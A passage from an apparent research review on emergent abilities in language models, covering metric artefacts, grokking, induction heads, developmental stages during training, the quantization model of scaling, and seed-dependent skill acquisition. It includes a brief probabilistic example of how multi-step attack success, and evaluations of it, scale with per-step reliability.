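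A flat overall score can also hide gains on some questions and losses on others. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted benchmark questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy ones rose, fell and then rose again. At first the two patterns cancelled out. To take invented numbers, if easy questions go 40, 50, 45, 70 and hard ones go 40, 30, 35, 45, the average goes 40, 40, 40, 57.5. The jump in the overall score comes partly from combining the two groups, but the reversals within each group are changes in the models' performance.

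### Where the dispute stands

Much of the later disagreement is about what "emergent" should mean. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers use the word for any ability a model was not explicitly trained for, whether or not it appeared suddenly. It also describes a rival explanation of the 2022 results, in which larger models get predictably better at using the examples in a prompt and at following instructions. On that view, one broad skill improves steadily and affects scores on many tests at once.

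The philosopher Vladimír Havlík thinks the debate over metrics misses the point. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he argues that a network's abilities are emergent because they arise from the interaction of many simple parts and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single neurons. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us whether abilities arrive suddenly, since an ability could be emergent in this sense and still improve gradually as models grow.

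Theorists now study both possibilities. Zhao's (2026) survey of deep-learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*, has one section on metrics and apparent jumps and another on solvable mathematical models of emergence. The 2023 paper also said that some abilities might really appear abruptly while others only seem to.

The evidence suggests that some jumps come from how models are scored and others do not. Exact-match scoring and small test sets probably explain much of the apparent suddenness in GPT-3's arithmetic, but they do not explain the thresholds that Du and colleagues found on MMLU and C-Eval. Most of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by 2026 standards, and from tasks that are easy for current models, so we can infer little from it about how often gradual or sudden improvement occurs at today's scale.

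Comparing models of different sizes also can't show a transition in the sense used for children, which is a change within one learner. Wei and colleagues call the jumps phase transitions, but a 13-billion-parameter model and a 175-billion-parameter model are separate learners, so comparing them is like testing different children at different ages.

### Which score matters for harm?

Wei defends exact match mainly because it often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and a close answer such as 37 is no use. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) makes a similar point with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, resemble the hurdle because one wrong step can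 ruin the result.

The same applies to many kinds of harm. Suppose an attack on a computer system needs 20 steps, and a model has the same independent chance of completing each one. At 80% per step, the whole attack succeeds about 1% of the time, at 90% about 12%, and at 99% about 82%. Calling this rise a measurement artefact would be misleading, because the victim is harmed when the whole attack succeeds, and the chance of that really does increase this fast, even though no single step improved suddenly.

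Testers who scored each step separately would see progress much earlier. But they would need to know the steps, and according to the blog post, people often can't break a task down this way before someone has solved it.

The whole-task score can also make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker who can easily retry doesn't need a reliable model. At 80% per step, each attempt has about a 1.2% chance of success, and 100 independent attempts have a 69% chance of at least one success. A test that allows only one attempt per task would most likely score the model close to zero.

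## Does a language model learn skills suddenly while its average error falls smoothly?

Checkpoints from a single training run can show how one model changes, which a comparison of finished models cannot. A language model's loss falls smoothly over most of a run. But loss is an average over all the text the model reads, so a skill that helps with one token in ten thousand could appear almost instantly without visibly changing the loss curve.

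Language models learn at least one important skill within a short window of training. It is much less certain that most skills appear this way, and the best-known theory that they do has been confirmed only on artificial tasks. This section looks at changes over training time within a single run, except for some of the evidence on that theory, which compares models of different sizes.

### Grokking

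In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on arithmetic puzzles often solved all their training examples early but failed on new examples until much later, when their test accuracy rose sharply. They called this grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low for around 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), then rose to nearly 100%.

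The trained network adds by rotation. It turns each number into angles, adds the angles, and scores every possible answer *c* roughly as follows:

score(*c*) = sum over *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

Each cosine equals 1 when *c* is the right answer. The network used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one value, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For example, with *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. With all five values, the same wrong answer scores 1.4 and the right answer scores 5.

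Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could check how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. For one measure, they deleted the five frequencies from the network's output and recorded its loss on the training pairs. If the network has only memorised the answers, the deletion does little damage. If it relies on rotation, the loss rises a lot. They found three phases:

| Epochs | Inside the network | Test accuracy |
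|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | memorises the training pairs | low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | builds the rotation method | low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | discards the memorised answers | rises to nearly 100% |

Weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking all the parameters slightly, seems to be the cause. It favours the rotation method, which works with smaller parameters than memorisation does. Test accuracy probably stays low in the middle phase because the memorised answers still interfere with the model's answers on new pairs. The ability therefore appears suddenly, although the mechanism behind it develops over 8,000 epochs.

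A developer could not have used these measures as an early warning, because Nanda and colleagues derived them from the finished network. They had to wait for the ability to appear before they could look for its beginnings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on the internal workings of models, describes this as the usual procedure. Even with the measures, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the test accuracy would rise.

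The long delay also depends on the set-up. Without weight decay or similar regularisation, these networks did not grok. With enough training data, training loss and test loss fell together, though both still fell sharply. A large language model is usually trained on most of its text only once or a few times, so it has less opportunity to memorise it all before generalising.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes a later explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete. (A circuit is a group of parameters that together carry out one computation.) They correctly predicted from this that "ungrokking" would occur, in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising when researchers continue training it on a much smaller dataset. Researchers could therefore test for hysteresis by shrinking the dataset and then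 enlarging it.

### Induction heads

The clearest sudden change in real language models involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley".

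This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds to each token some information about the token before it, so "Dursley" is marked as having followed "Mrs". When "Mrs" comes up again, the second head uses that information to locate "Dursley" and makes it more likely as the next token. The pair works even on random sequences, so the model has learned a general procedure and not just a list of common phrases.

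Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic analysed 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning, which is how much better a model predicts when it has more preceding text. Their score is the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th. It was below 0.15 until a model had read about 2.5 billion tokens, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. For the larger models, the change took perhaps 1 to 2% of training.

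Induction heads formed in the same window. The average loss curve also had a small bump there, the only one in the run, which suggests that the change affected very many tokens. Learning a skill such as arithmetic would change the average loss far too little to be visible on that curve.

The models got worse at some predictions. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because until then "Mrs" had always come before "Dursley". Children who move from Rule II to Rule III on the balance scale should have a similar setback.

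Two experiments support the idea that induction heads cause the improvement:

- **Changing the design.** One-layer transformers do not normally form induction heads, and their in-context learning hardly improves. When the researchers gave each head direct access to information about the previous token, one-layer models showed the sudden improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier than before.
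- **Removing the heads.** When they switched off the induction heads in small models built only from attention layers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared.

The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 checkpoints for the large ones, so two changes could easily appear to coincide. The score also measures only one kind of in-context learning. Other researchers have since traced the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt to a different set of heads.

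### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether someone could know the date of this change before training starts. They trained models with different batch sizes (*B*, the number of passages the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters) and context sizes (*C*, the length of each passage in tokens). A simple formula fitted the results:

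tokens read before induction heads form ≈ 574,000 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

For batches of 16 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, the formula places the change at about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 adjustments. For batches of 512 such passages, it places the change at about 407 million tokens, but only 780 adjustments. With larger batches, the change therefore comes after more tokens but fewer adjustments.

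Predicted and observed dates correlated at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Six of the set-ups gave similar dates when repeated with other random seeds. The result is impressive, but Aoyama and colleagues knew what they were looking for and fitted the formula to runs in which it had appeared, an advantage nobody has with a skill that no model has yet shown.

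The scoring rule makes only a small difference here. All four measures that the researchers tried rose abruptly at about the same time. The share of patterns that a model completes correctly rose slightly later than the others, since a model gets no credit on this measure for moving the right token from last place to second.

The training text affects how abrupt the rise is. When Aoyama and colleagues used fewer passages with repeated word pairs, the induction heads developed more slowly, but the point at which they began to form did not shift significantly. Shorter passages also slowed their development, and the heads never formed when passages had 16 tokens or fewer. The same learning algorithm can therefore produce a steep rise, a gentle one or none, depending on how often the skill helps the model predict the text.

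In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on an artificial task. They proved that its training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible parameter values, and found that three of these account for the induction head. In their set-up, the time before the induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, whereas Aoyama and colleagues found that longer passages reduce the number of adjustments needed. The difference probably comes from the data, because a longer passage of ordinary text contains more repetitions to learn from. A formula that predicts when a jump will happen may therefore not work for a different kind of text.

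### Five stages in a small model

Both of these research programmes began with a known skill. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to find stages without choosing a skill in advance. They tracked the local learning coefficient, an estimate of the model's complexity.

The coefficient describes how precisely training has to set the parameters. If V is the volume of parameter settings near the current one whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum, then V shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks, where λ is the coefficient.

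If a model has two parameters, *x* and *y*, and its loss is *x*² + *y*², the acceptable settings form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is *x*², then *y* can take any value, and the acceptable settings form a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold. A low coefficient therefore means that many changes to the parameters make no difference to the loss, and in that sense the model is simpler than its parameter count suggests. Researchers estimate the coefficient by making small random changes to the parameters and measuring how much the loss rises.

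Hoogland and colleagues applied this to a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They looked for moments when the coefficient stopped changing, treated these as boundaries between stages, and then searched for what the model had learned in each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
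| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | It learns common phrases and starts to use word position |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | The first half of the induction circuit develops; complexity falls |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | No significant change identified |

Four of the five stages match a recognisable change in the model, which is encouraging because the researchers had not told the method what to look for. The exception, stage 5, covers two-thirds of the run. Either little of importance happened in it or the researchers' tests missed it. They also found five stages, with no identified change in the last, in a smaller transformer trained on artificial regression problems.

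There is some evidence that their tests were incomplete. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same language model and found a previously unnoticed structure for handling spaces and line breaks. But this structure does not fill the gap, because it was already taking shape in stages 2 and 3. Its development looked much the same in four copies of the model with different seeds.

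These stages are periods of change separated by brief pauses, not transitions, and a stage can last thousands of steps. The two halves of the induction circuit began to work together in stage 2, before there was any measurable sign of it in the model's outputs or attention. Hoogland and colleagues looked for pauses against the logarithm of training time, which gives extra weight to late changes. On that scale, a change at a given rate per step counts 50 times as much at step 50,000 as at step 1,000.

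The fall in complexity during stage 3 is a puzzle for theory because, in the networks that Saxe and colleagues solved, complexity only increases as the network learns finer distinctions. The mathematics behind the local learning coefficient comes from a different kind of statistical learning. Hoogland and colleagues also accept that they have shown only that changes in complexity coincide with changes in behaviour, not that they cause them.

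### Breakthroughs hidden in the average

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that sudden changes occur throughout training but don't show up in the average loss. Estes's warning about average learning curves applies here too, although the loss is averaged over pieces of text rather than over learners.

They divide the loss in two ways. First, they follow the loss on each token separately. Then they split each token's loss according to the direction in which the parameters moved. Between two checkpoints, the change is approximately

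change in loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved), plus a correction for curvature.

The second step matters because opposite effects can cancel. Suppose movement in one direction lowers the loss on a token by 0.30, while movement in another raises it by 0.28. The net loss on the token falls by only 0.02, so its learning curve looks nearly flat.

The researchers tried the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. They grouped tokens with similar learning curves and checked whether each group corresponded to a skill. Ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate carrying, the skill of adding a 1 from the previous column. In the best group for carrying, only 51% of the tokens required it. When the researchers split the loss by direction, 97% of the tokens in the best group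 required carrying.

The researchers also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and found groups that matched points of grammar. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital". Along one direction of movement, the loss on these phrases fell while the loss on similar-looking items in lists rose.

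The method clearly finds structure that the average hides, but it is less clear that this structure arrives suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues report that 35.5% of their groups had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. They date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and call it hidden if, on average across the group, this moment comes after step 1,000, by which point the overall loss has levelled off. Even a curve that bends only slightly has a moment of greatest acceleration. The 35.5% figure therefore shows that many curves bend late but gives little information about how sharply they bend.

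The researchers also selected data in a way that favours tidy learning curves. For each direction, they discarded every token whose loss rose along it, which removed nearly half the tokens in the addition experiment and more than half in the English one. And if two effects cancel, a sharp change along one direction may alter the model's mechanism without changing what it can do. Someone watching for a dangerous ability would care about changes in what the model can do.

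The method also needs frequent checkpoints, which the researchers acknowledge may not be practical for larger models. They measured the addition model every 20 training steps.

### GPT-2 and 54 children

A direct comparison with children supports a more gradual picture. For *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each with a different random seed. Every 100 training steps, they gave each copy 96 tests of grammar and meaning. A typical test consists of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical one the higher probability.

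The researchers wanted to distinguish sequential from parallel learning. In sequential learning, a hard skill starts to improve only after the easier ones are in place. In parallel learning, all skills improve from the start but at different speeds. Both can make skills appear in the same order if a researcher records only when each skill passes some threshold, which is often all that anyone can record in children.

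The 48 copies scored above chance on 64 of the tests and learned them in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.74 between copies. The researchers divided these tests into early, middle and late groups according to when the models finished learning them. In every group, including the late one, 95% of the tests were already improving within the first 300 steps.

Evanson and colleagues compared GPT-2 with recordings of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to nearly 6 years. The children who produced relative clauses ("the boy that I saw") generally also produced questions, and those who produced questions also produced simple sentences. On the closest matching tests, 46 of the 48 copies of GPT-2 learned these skills in the same order, from simple sentences to questions to relative clauses.

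That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 48 copies all had the same design and training text and tended to agree with each other anyway. Three skills can come in six orders, so if each copy had picked its own order at random, about eight would have matched the children's order. A single order shared by the copies would have had a one-in-six chance of matching, even if it had nothing to do with children.

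The early improvement may also come from a shortcut rather than the skill the test is meant to measure. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can choose the right verb by matching it to the nearest noun, "lady", but the same shortcut gives the wrong verb in "The cat of the ladies is hungry". On the hardest of the three constructions, the models never beat chance when this shortcut failed. Their scores rose because of the shortcut, and they had not yet learned the grammar, either gradually or suddenly. A much larger GPT-2 trained on over 200 times as much text got more than 75% of these difficult cases right.

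Skills learned in parallel could still jump late. Accuracy on a skill could rise from 50% to 55% in the first few hundred steps, stay there, and then jump to 90%. Evanson and colleagues mostly plotted averages over many tests and 48 copies of the model, which could hide such a jump. In Saxe and colleagues' two-layer network, too, every distinction grows from the first step, although the growth is tiny for a long time. A test that only compares the probabilities of two sentences might detect a very slight preference long before the skill is useful.

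Evanson and colleagues show that a sufficiently sensitive test can detect early traces of a skill. It is hard to tell, though, whether those traces come from the skill itself or from a shortcut that also scores points on the test.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a theory in which every skill is all-or-none and the loss is smooth anyway. They call the basic skills quanta, after the indivisible units of energy in physics. A quantum might be a single fact or a short procedure, such as continuing a numbered list. The theory makes three assumptions:

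1. A model either has a quantum or lacks it.
2. The model learns the most useful quanta first.
3. The frequencies with which quanta are useful follow a power law. If *p*ₖ is the share of predictions that need the *k*-th most common quantum, then *p*ₖ is proportional to *k*^−(α+1), where α is a positive number.

In the simplest version, each prediction needs exactly one quantum. Its loss is *b* if the model lacks that quantum and *a* if the model has it. After the model has learned the first *n* quanta, its average loss is

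L(*n*) = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × (*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …).

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that the model still can't handle. For large *n* it is close to the integral of *k*^−(α+1) from *n* to infinity, which is proportional to *n*^−α. The loss that learning can still remove therefore shrinks as *n*^−α, a smooth power law like those researchers see in real models.

To get dates from this, Michaud and colleagues suggest that the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, so a skill that is half as common takes twice as long. Take α = 1, and suppose the first skill takes 100 steps. The second, which is a quarter as common, arrives at step 400, the third at step 900, and the *k*-th at step 100 × *k*². If the removable loss starts at 100%, training goes like this:

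| Training step | Skills learned | Loss removed by the newest skill | Removable loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 60.8% | 39.2% |
| 400 | 2 | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| 2,500 | 5 | 2.4% | 11.0% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.61% | 5.8% |
| 40,000 | 20 | 0.15% | 3.0% |
| 160,000 | 40 | 0.04% | 1.5% |

After the first few skills, quadrupling the number of steps doubles the number of skills and cuts the loss by about half. The later part of this curve would look smooth on a graph. But a test of the 40th skill alone would give 0% at step 159,999 and 100% at step 160,000, while the average loss fell by only 0.04% of its starting value. As in McMurray's model of children's vocabulary, the individual jumps are not visible in the total.

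The theory also explains why scores jump on some benchmarks and not on others. A score will jump if the benchmark depends on one quantum, or on several of similar frequency, and will climb gradually if the quanta it needs are spread widely through the sequence. In principle, someone could estimate when a model will learn a skill by measuring how often that skill would help to predict the training text.

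### Evidence from artificial tasks

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data built to satisfy its assumptions. They trained a network on 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. To solve each puzzle, the network had to discover which three digits in a string of 100 mattered and determine whether the number of 1s among them was odd or even. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different puzzles, while the average loss fell smoothly. This confirms that the mechanism is possible, but it can't show that language has the same structure.

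Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, repeated the demonstration with 64 similar puzzles and found that the fall in average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the fall in loss on the median puzzle. The network generally learned more common puzzles earlier (rank correlation 0.80).

Minniti and colleagues' main addition is that the order should depend on difficulty as well as frequency, and that difficulty depends on what the network already knows. Learning to compute *x*⁸ is hard from scratch but easier for a network that can already square a number, since it only has to square three times. In their model, the time to learn a skill is therefore proportional to its difficulty, given what the network already knows, and inversely proportional to its frequency. In one experiment, they varied how often the network saw simple puzzles and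 harder puzzles built on them. The network learned the simple ones first when the two were about equally common, but usually learned the harder ones first when those were five times as common, apparently by a direct route that bypassed the simple ones.

This complicates any plan to watch for the building blocks of a dangerous skill, because a model may not acquire them first. In other cases the building blocks can be detected first. Minniti and colleagues made puzzles that needed two separate abilities. On one puzzle, the loss dropped partway as the network acquired the first ability, stayed level, and dropped again when it acquired the second. A tester who noticed the partial drop would have had some warning before the network acquired both abilities.

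They then tried a slightly more realistic task, turning digits into English number names, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They trained a small transformer on 300 numbers and used its checkpoints to extract 13 candidate units. Some units developed almost immediately, and the rest developed in separate bands between about steps 250 and 1,500. A simplified model built from these units matched the original transformer's predictions 84.7% of the time.

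The extraction method assumes that each unit is either relevant or irrelevant to a given prediction, so it would find on-or-off units even if the transformer used them in degrees. Latent class analysis of children's rules has the same problem. But the extraction method does not force the units to appear in steps, so the separate times at which they appear are better evidence than their on-or-off form. Minniti and colleagues have not yet tried the method on ordinary text, and they say it is unclear how far the theory applies to complex skills that may develop gradually.

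### Is ordinary language learned in units?

The evidence from ordinary text comes mainly from comparing models of different sizes. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, on about 10 million tokens. The models had from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Average loss fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083 across the six smallest models, but the largest did not fit the trend.

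If predicting each token depended on a single all-or-none skill, the token's loss should drop at one model size, and the losses across tokens should form two clusters. Some tokens' losses did drop at one size, but most fell at several sizes, and the losses did not form two clusters. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many of these skills, which they call quanta, much as height depends on many genes.

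That could be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve, so the theory fits a skill that improves across several model sizes about as well as one that improves at a single size. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that *everything* a model learns is discrete, and they grant that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

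The researchers also looked for the quanta themselves. If two predictions call for similar adjustments to a model's parameters, they may rely on the same skill. Using the smallest model, the researchers grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of these adjustments. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. According to the theory, the sizes of the groups should fall with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured value was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

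The measurement agrees with the prediction, but only because the test is too imprecise to distinguish an exponent of −1.08 from one of −1.24, so it gives the theory little support. To halve its removable loss, a model must learn about 4,200 times as many skills if the exponent is −1.08, but only 18 times as many if it is −1.24.

Other theorists accept the idea of separate skills but disagree about how models learn them. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law in skill frequency from the structure of the data instead of assuming it. Its model suggests that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel, not strictly one after another. This would fit the results of Evanson and colleagues better than a model in which each skill is either absent or fully learned.

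*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training time. It proposes a domino model instead, in which learning of each skill starts when the previous skill is complete. Pythia's exponent is too small to distinguish the two models easily. Given its exponent of 0.083 for model size, the quantization model predicts an exponent of 0.077 for training time, while the domino model predicts 0.083.

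More detailed data would help more than another theory. Michaud and colleagues point out that the sharp drops in loss on individual tokens might be noise, because they trained only one model of each size. They suggest training several models of each size with different seeds and checking whether the average loss on a token across those models still drops sharply. If it does, noise is an unlikely explanation. A smooth average would leave the question open, because it could hide jumps in the individual models.

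## Do copies of a model split into those that have a skill and those that lack it?

Researchers have trained many copies of the same small model with different random seeds, which is the nearest AI equivalent of testing many children of the same age. On some tasks, the copies split into a group that has the skill and a group that lacks it, and larger models are more likely to have it. Testing only one model of each size can therefore make an ability seem to appear all at once as size increases. Most of this evidence compares models of different sizes, but some of it follows each copy over the course of training.

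### Better odds at larger sizes

Suppose a developer trains 20 copies of a model at each of four sizes, and every copy solves either all the problems on a test or none.

| Parameters | Copies scoring 0% | Copies scoring 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| 2 billion | 12 | 8 | 40% |
| 4 billion | 7 | 13 | 65% |
| 8 billion | 2 | 18 | 90% |

The average score rises steadily from 20% to 90% as the models get larger, although every copy scores either 0% or 100%. A developer who trains only one model of each size doesn't see that average. With these odds, the developer has a 62% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 100%. The jump is most likely between 2 and 4 billion parameters, but it could come one size earlier or later, so developers using the same design could report different thresholds. The developer also has a 32% chance of finding the skill at one size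 and not at a larger one.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found much the same pattern in small transformers trained to add. They trained 200 copies at each size on sums of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. Every copy of the smallest models failed. Successful copies appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Beyond that point, the share of copies scoring above 20% rose gradually, while the most common score jumped at one size.

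The minimum model size for a skill can therefore be well below the size at which a typical copy learns it. Someone who trains only one model per size will probably miss the successes at smaller sizes and overestimate the minimum.

A copy's odds of learning a skill do not always improve with model size. The researchers trained 250 copies of each size on a counting task and found that as the models got wider, the average score first fell and then rose. It fell because fewer copies succeeded, even though the scores of the successful copies kept improving with width.

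Exact-match scoring could have produced the two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. The copies still formed two clusters.

### Two rules for making a question

The closest parallel to children's rules on the balance scale comes from grammar. To turn "The dog that can't swim can bark" into the question "Can the dog that can't swim bark?", a speaker has to move the main verb's "can" to the front. A simpler rule, moving whichever auxiliary verb comes first, produces "Can't the dog that swim can bark?" Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on questions that fit both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules disagree. A model scores 100% on this test if it follows the correct rule and 0% if it follows the simpler one.

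The experiment included 80 trained copies of each design. Most copies with six layers scored 100%, and some scored 0%. Copies with three layers clustered around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. The low-scoring six-layer copies had learned a definite but wrong rule, much like a child who reliably follows Rule I.

The third experiment used real language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training 80 copies from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mix, most copies of the smaller model scored near 0%. With 10% MMLU, they split into two clusters, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or more. With more than 20% MMLU, all 80 copies scored around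 25% or better. The larger model did so reliably with only 10% MMLU.

A copy that scores 0%, far below the level of guessing, is failing to produce valid answers. The split is therefore mainly between copies that relearned the multiple-choice format and copies that did not, and is weak evidence of how well they know the subjects. The models had known the format before the researchers erased the layers, so this experiment tests relearning.

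For the grammar task and the 10% MMLU mix, the researchers confirmed the clusters with Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest gap between the data and the single-peaked distribution that fits them best. For MMLU, single-peaked data would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times, even with loss as the score. The copies' loss on their training text had only one peak, so the split was specific to the skill.

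### Late, or never?

A copy that lacks a skill at the end of training might have learned it with more time. Suppose copies of a model learn a skill at times spread evenly between steps 50,000 and 250,000, and training stops at step 143,000. Just under half will have the skill, and the rest will look incapable of it even though they would have learned it by step 250,000.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues followed copies of models through training and found that the copies acquired skills at different times. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each and 154 checkpoints per run. In the main task, the model is given a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and has to supply that number. They counted the skill as present once the right number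 was the model's most likely next token.

Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten copies with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, which Baherwani and colleagues offer as the reason Zhao's team found higher success rates in larger models. If only 74% of models of a given size learned the task, ten out of ten would succeed about one time in twenty, so these results don't show that every model of either size would learn it.

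"The task" here is also a single prompt. When the researchers tried several strings, the same model learned to complete them at different times, so a test with many strings would show a more gradual rise than any one string does. Their follow-up analysis of the 410-million-parameter models included only the seven of ten copies that completed every string.

On a single string, the probability of the right number stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Probability is a continuous score, so the jump did not come from scoring answers as pass or fail. But the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens. The in-context learning score in Anthropic's models took about 2.5 billion tokens to rise, so a change lasting nearly that long could look instantaneous here.

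### Moving attention back in time

Baherwani and colleagues then examined what had changed inside the models. They took the first checkpoint that had the skill and recorded which parts of the prompt each attention head attended to. They imposed these attention patterns on the previous checkpoint, one head at a time, leaving everything else unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much each one raised the probability of the right answer, then imposed the patterns of the top 16 together.

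This restored most of the skill in a model that did not yet have it. No single head was enough, and the effect grew with the number of heads added. Two of the important heads had at first attended almost evenly to all earlier tokens, then switched to the two patterns that make up an induction circuit. Results were similar on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out that "Mary" completes a sentence in which John gives something to someone.

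The earlier checkpoint must already have had most of the other components needed for the skill. This is consistent with several components developing separately and the skill appearing once the last one has developed. But like Nanda's measures for grokking, the method gives no early warning, because it depends on a later checkpoint.

Artificial tasks suggest why luck matters. In one, a transformer read 16 binary digits and had to produce 16 new ones, each determined by whether the sum of three particular input digits was odd or even. It learned the outputs one by one in sudden steps, in an order that varied with the random seed. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right digits, the long plateaus disappeared and it learned almost at once. Adding attention heads also helped. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern independently, so more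 heads give a model more chances to find one. This would explain both why luck matters and why larger models are more likely to acquire a skill, but they have tested it only on artificial tasks.

### Jumps, clusters and the levels between

Few researchers have looked for the catastrophe flags in neural networks by name. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) notes that the field still lacks a rigorous analysis of how a network's stable states appear and disappear during learning. But many experiments provide evidence about the flags. Most vary a training setting, such as the amount of data, instead of tracking changes over training time. This suits the cusp model well, because a researcher can hold the setting constant until the network settles, and can also return it to an earlier value.

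Sudden jumps are easy to find. In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) took networks that recognise handwritten digits and raised a penalty on large parameters in steps, retraining after each one. The error rose in five main jumps, at which the networks lost the ability to recognise particular digits. Three separately trained networks jumped at the same points. The networks had time to settle at each penalty level, so these jumps are better evidence of a transition than a steep curve over training time.

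Smooth learning can produce steep curves over training time, as in McMurray's simulated vocabulary. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) shows how this can happen in grokking. A network's internal representation of a rule strengthens smoothly, but its accuracy jumps if most test answers change from wrong to right when the representation reaches about the same strength.

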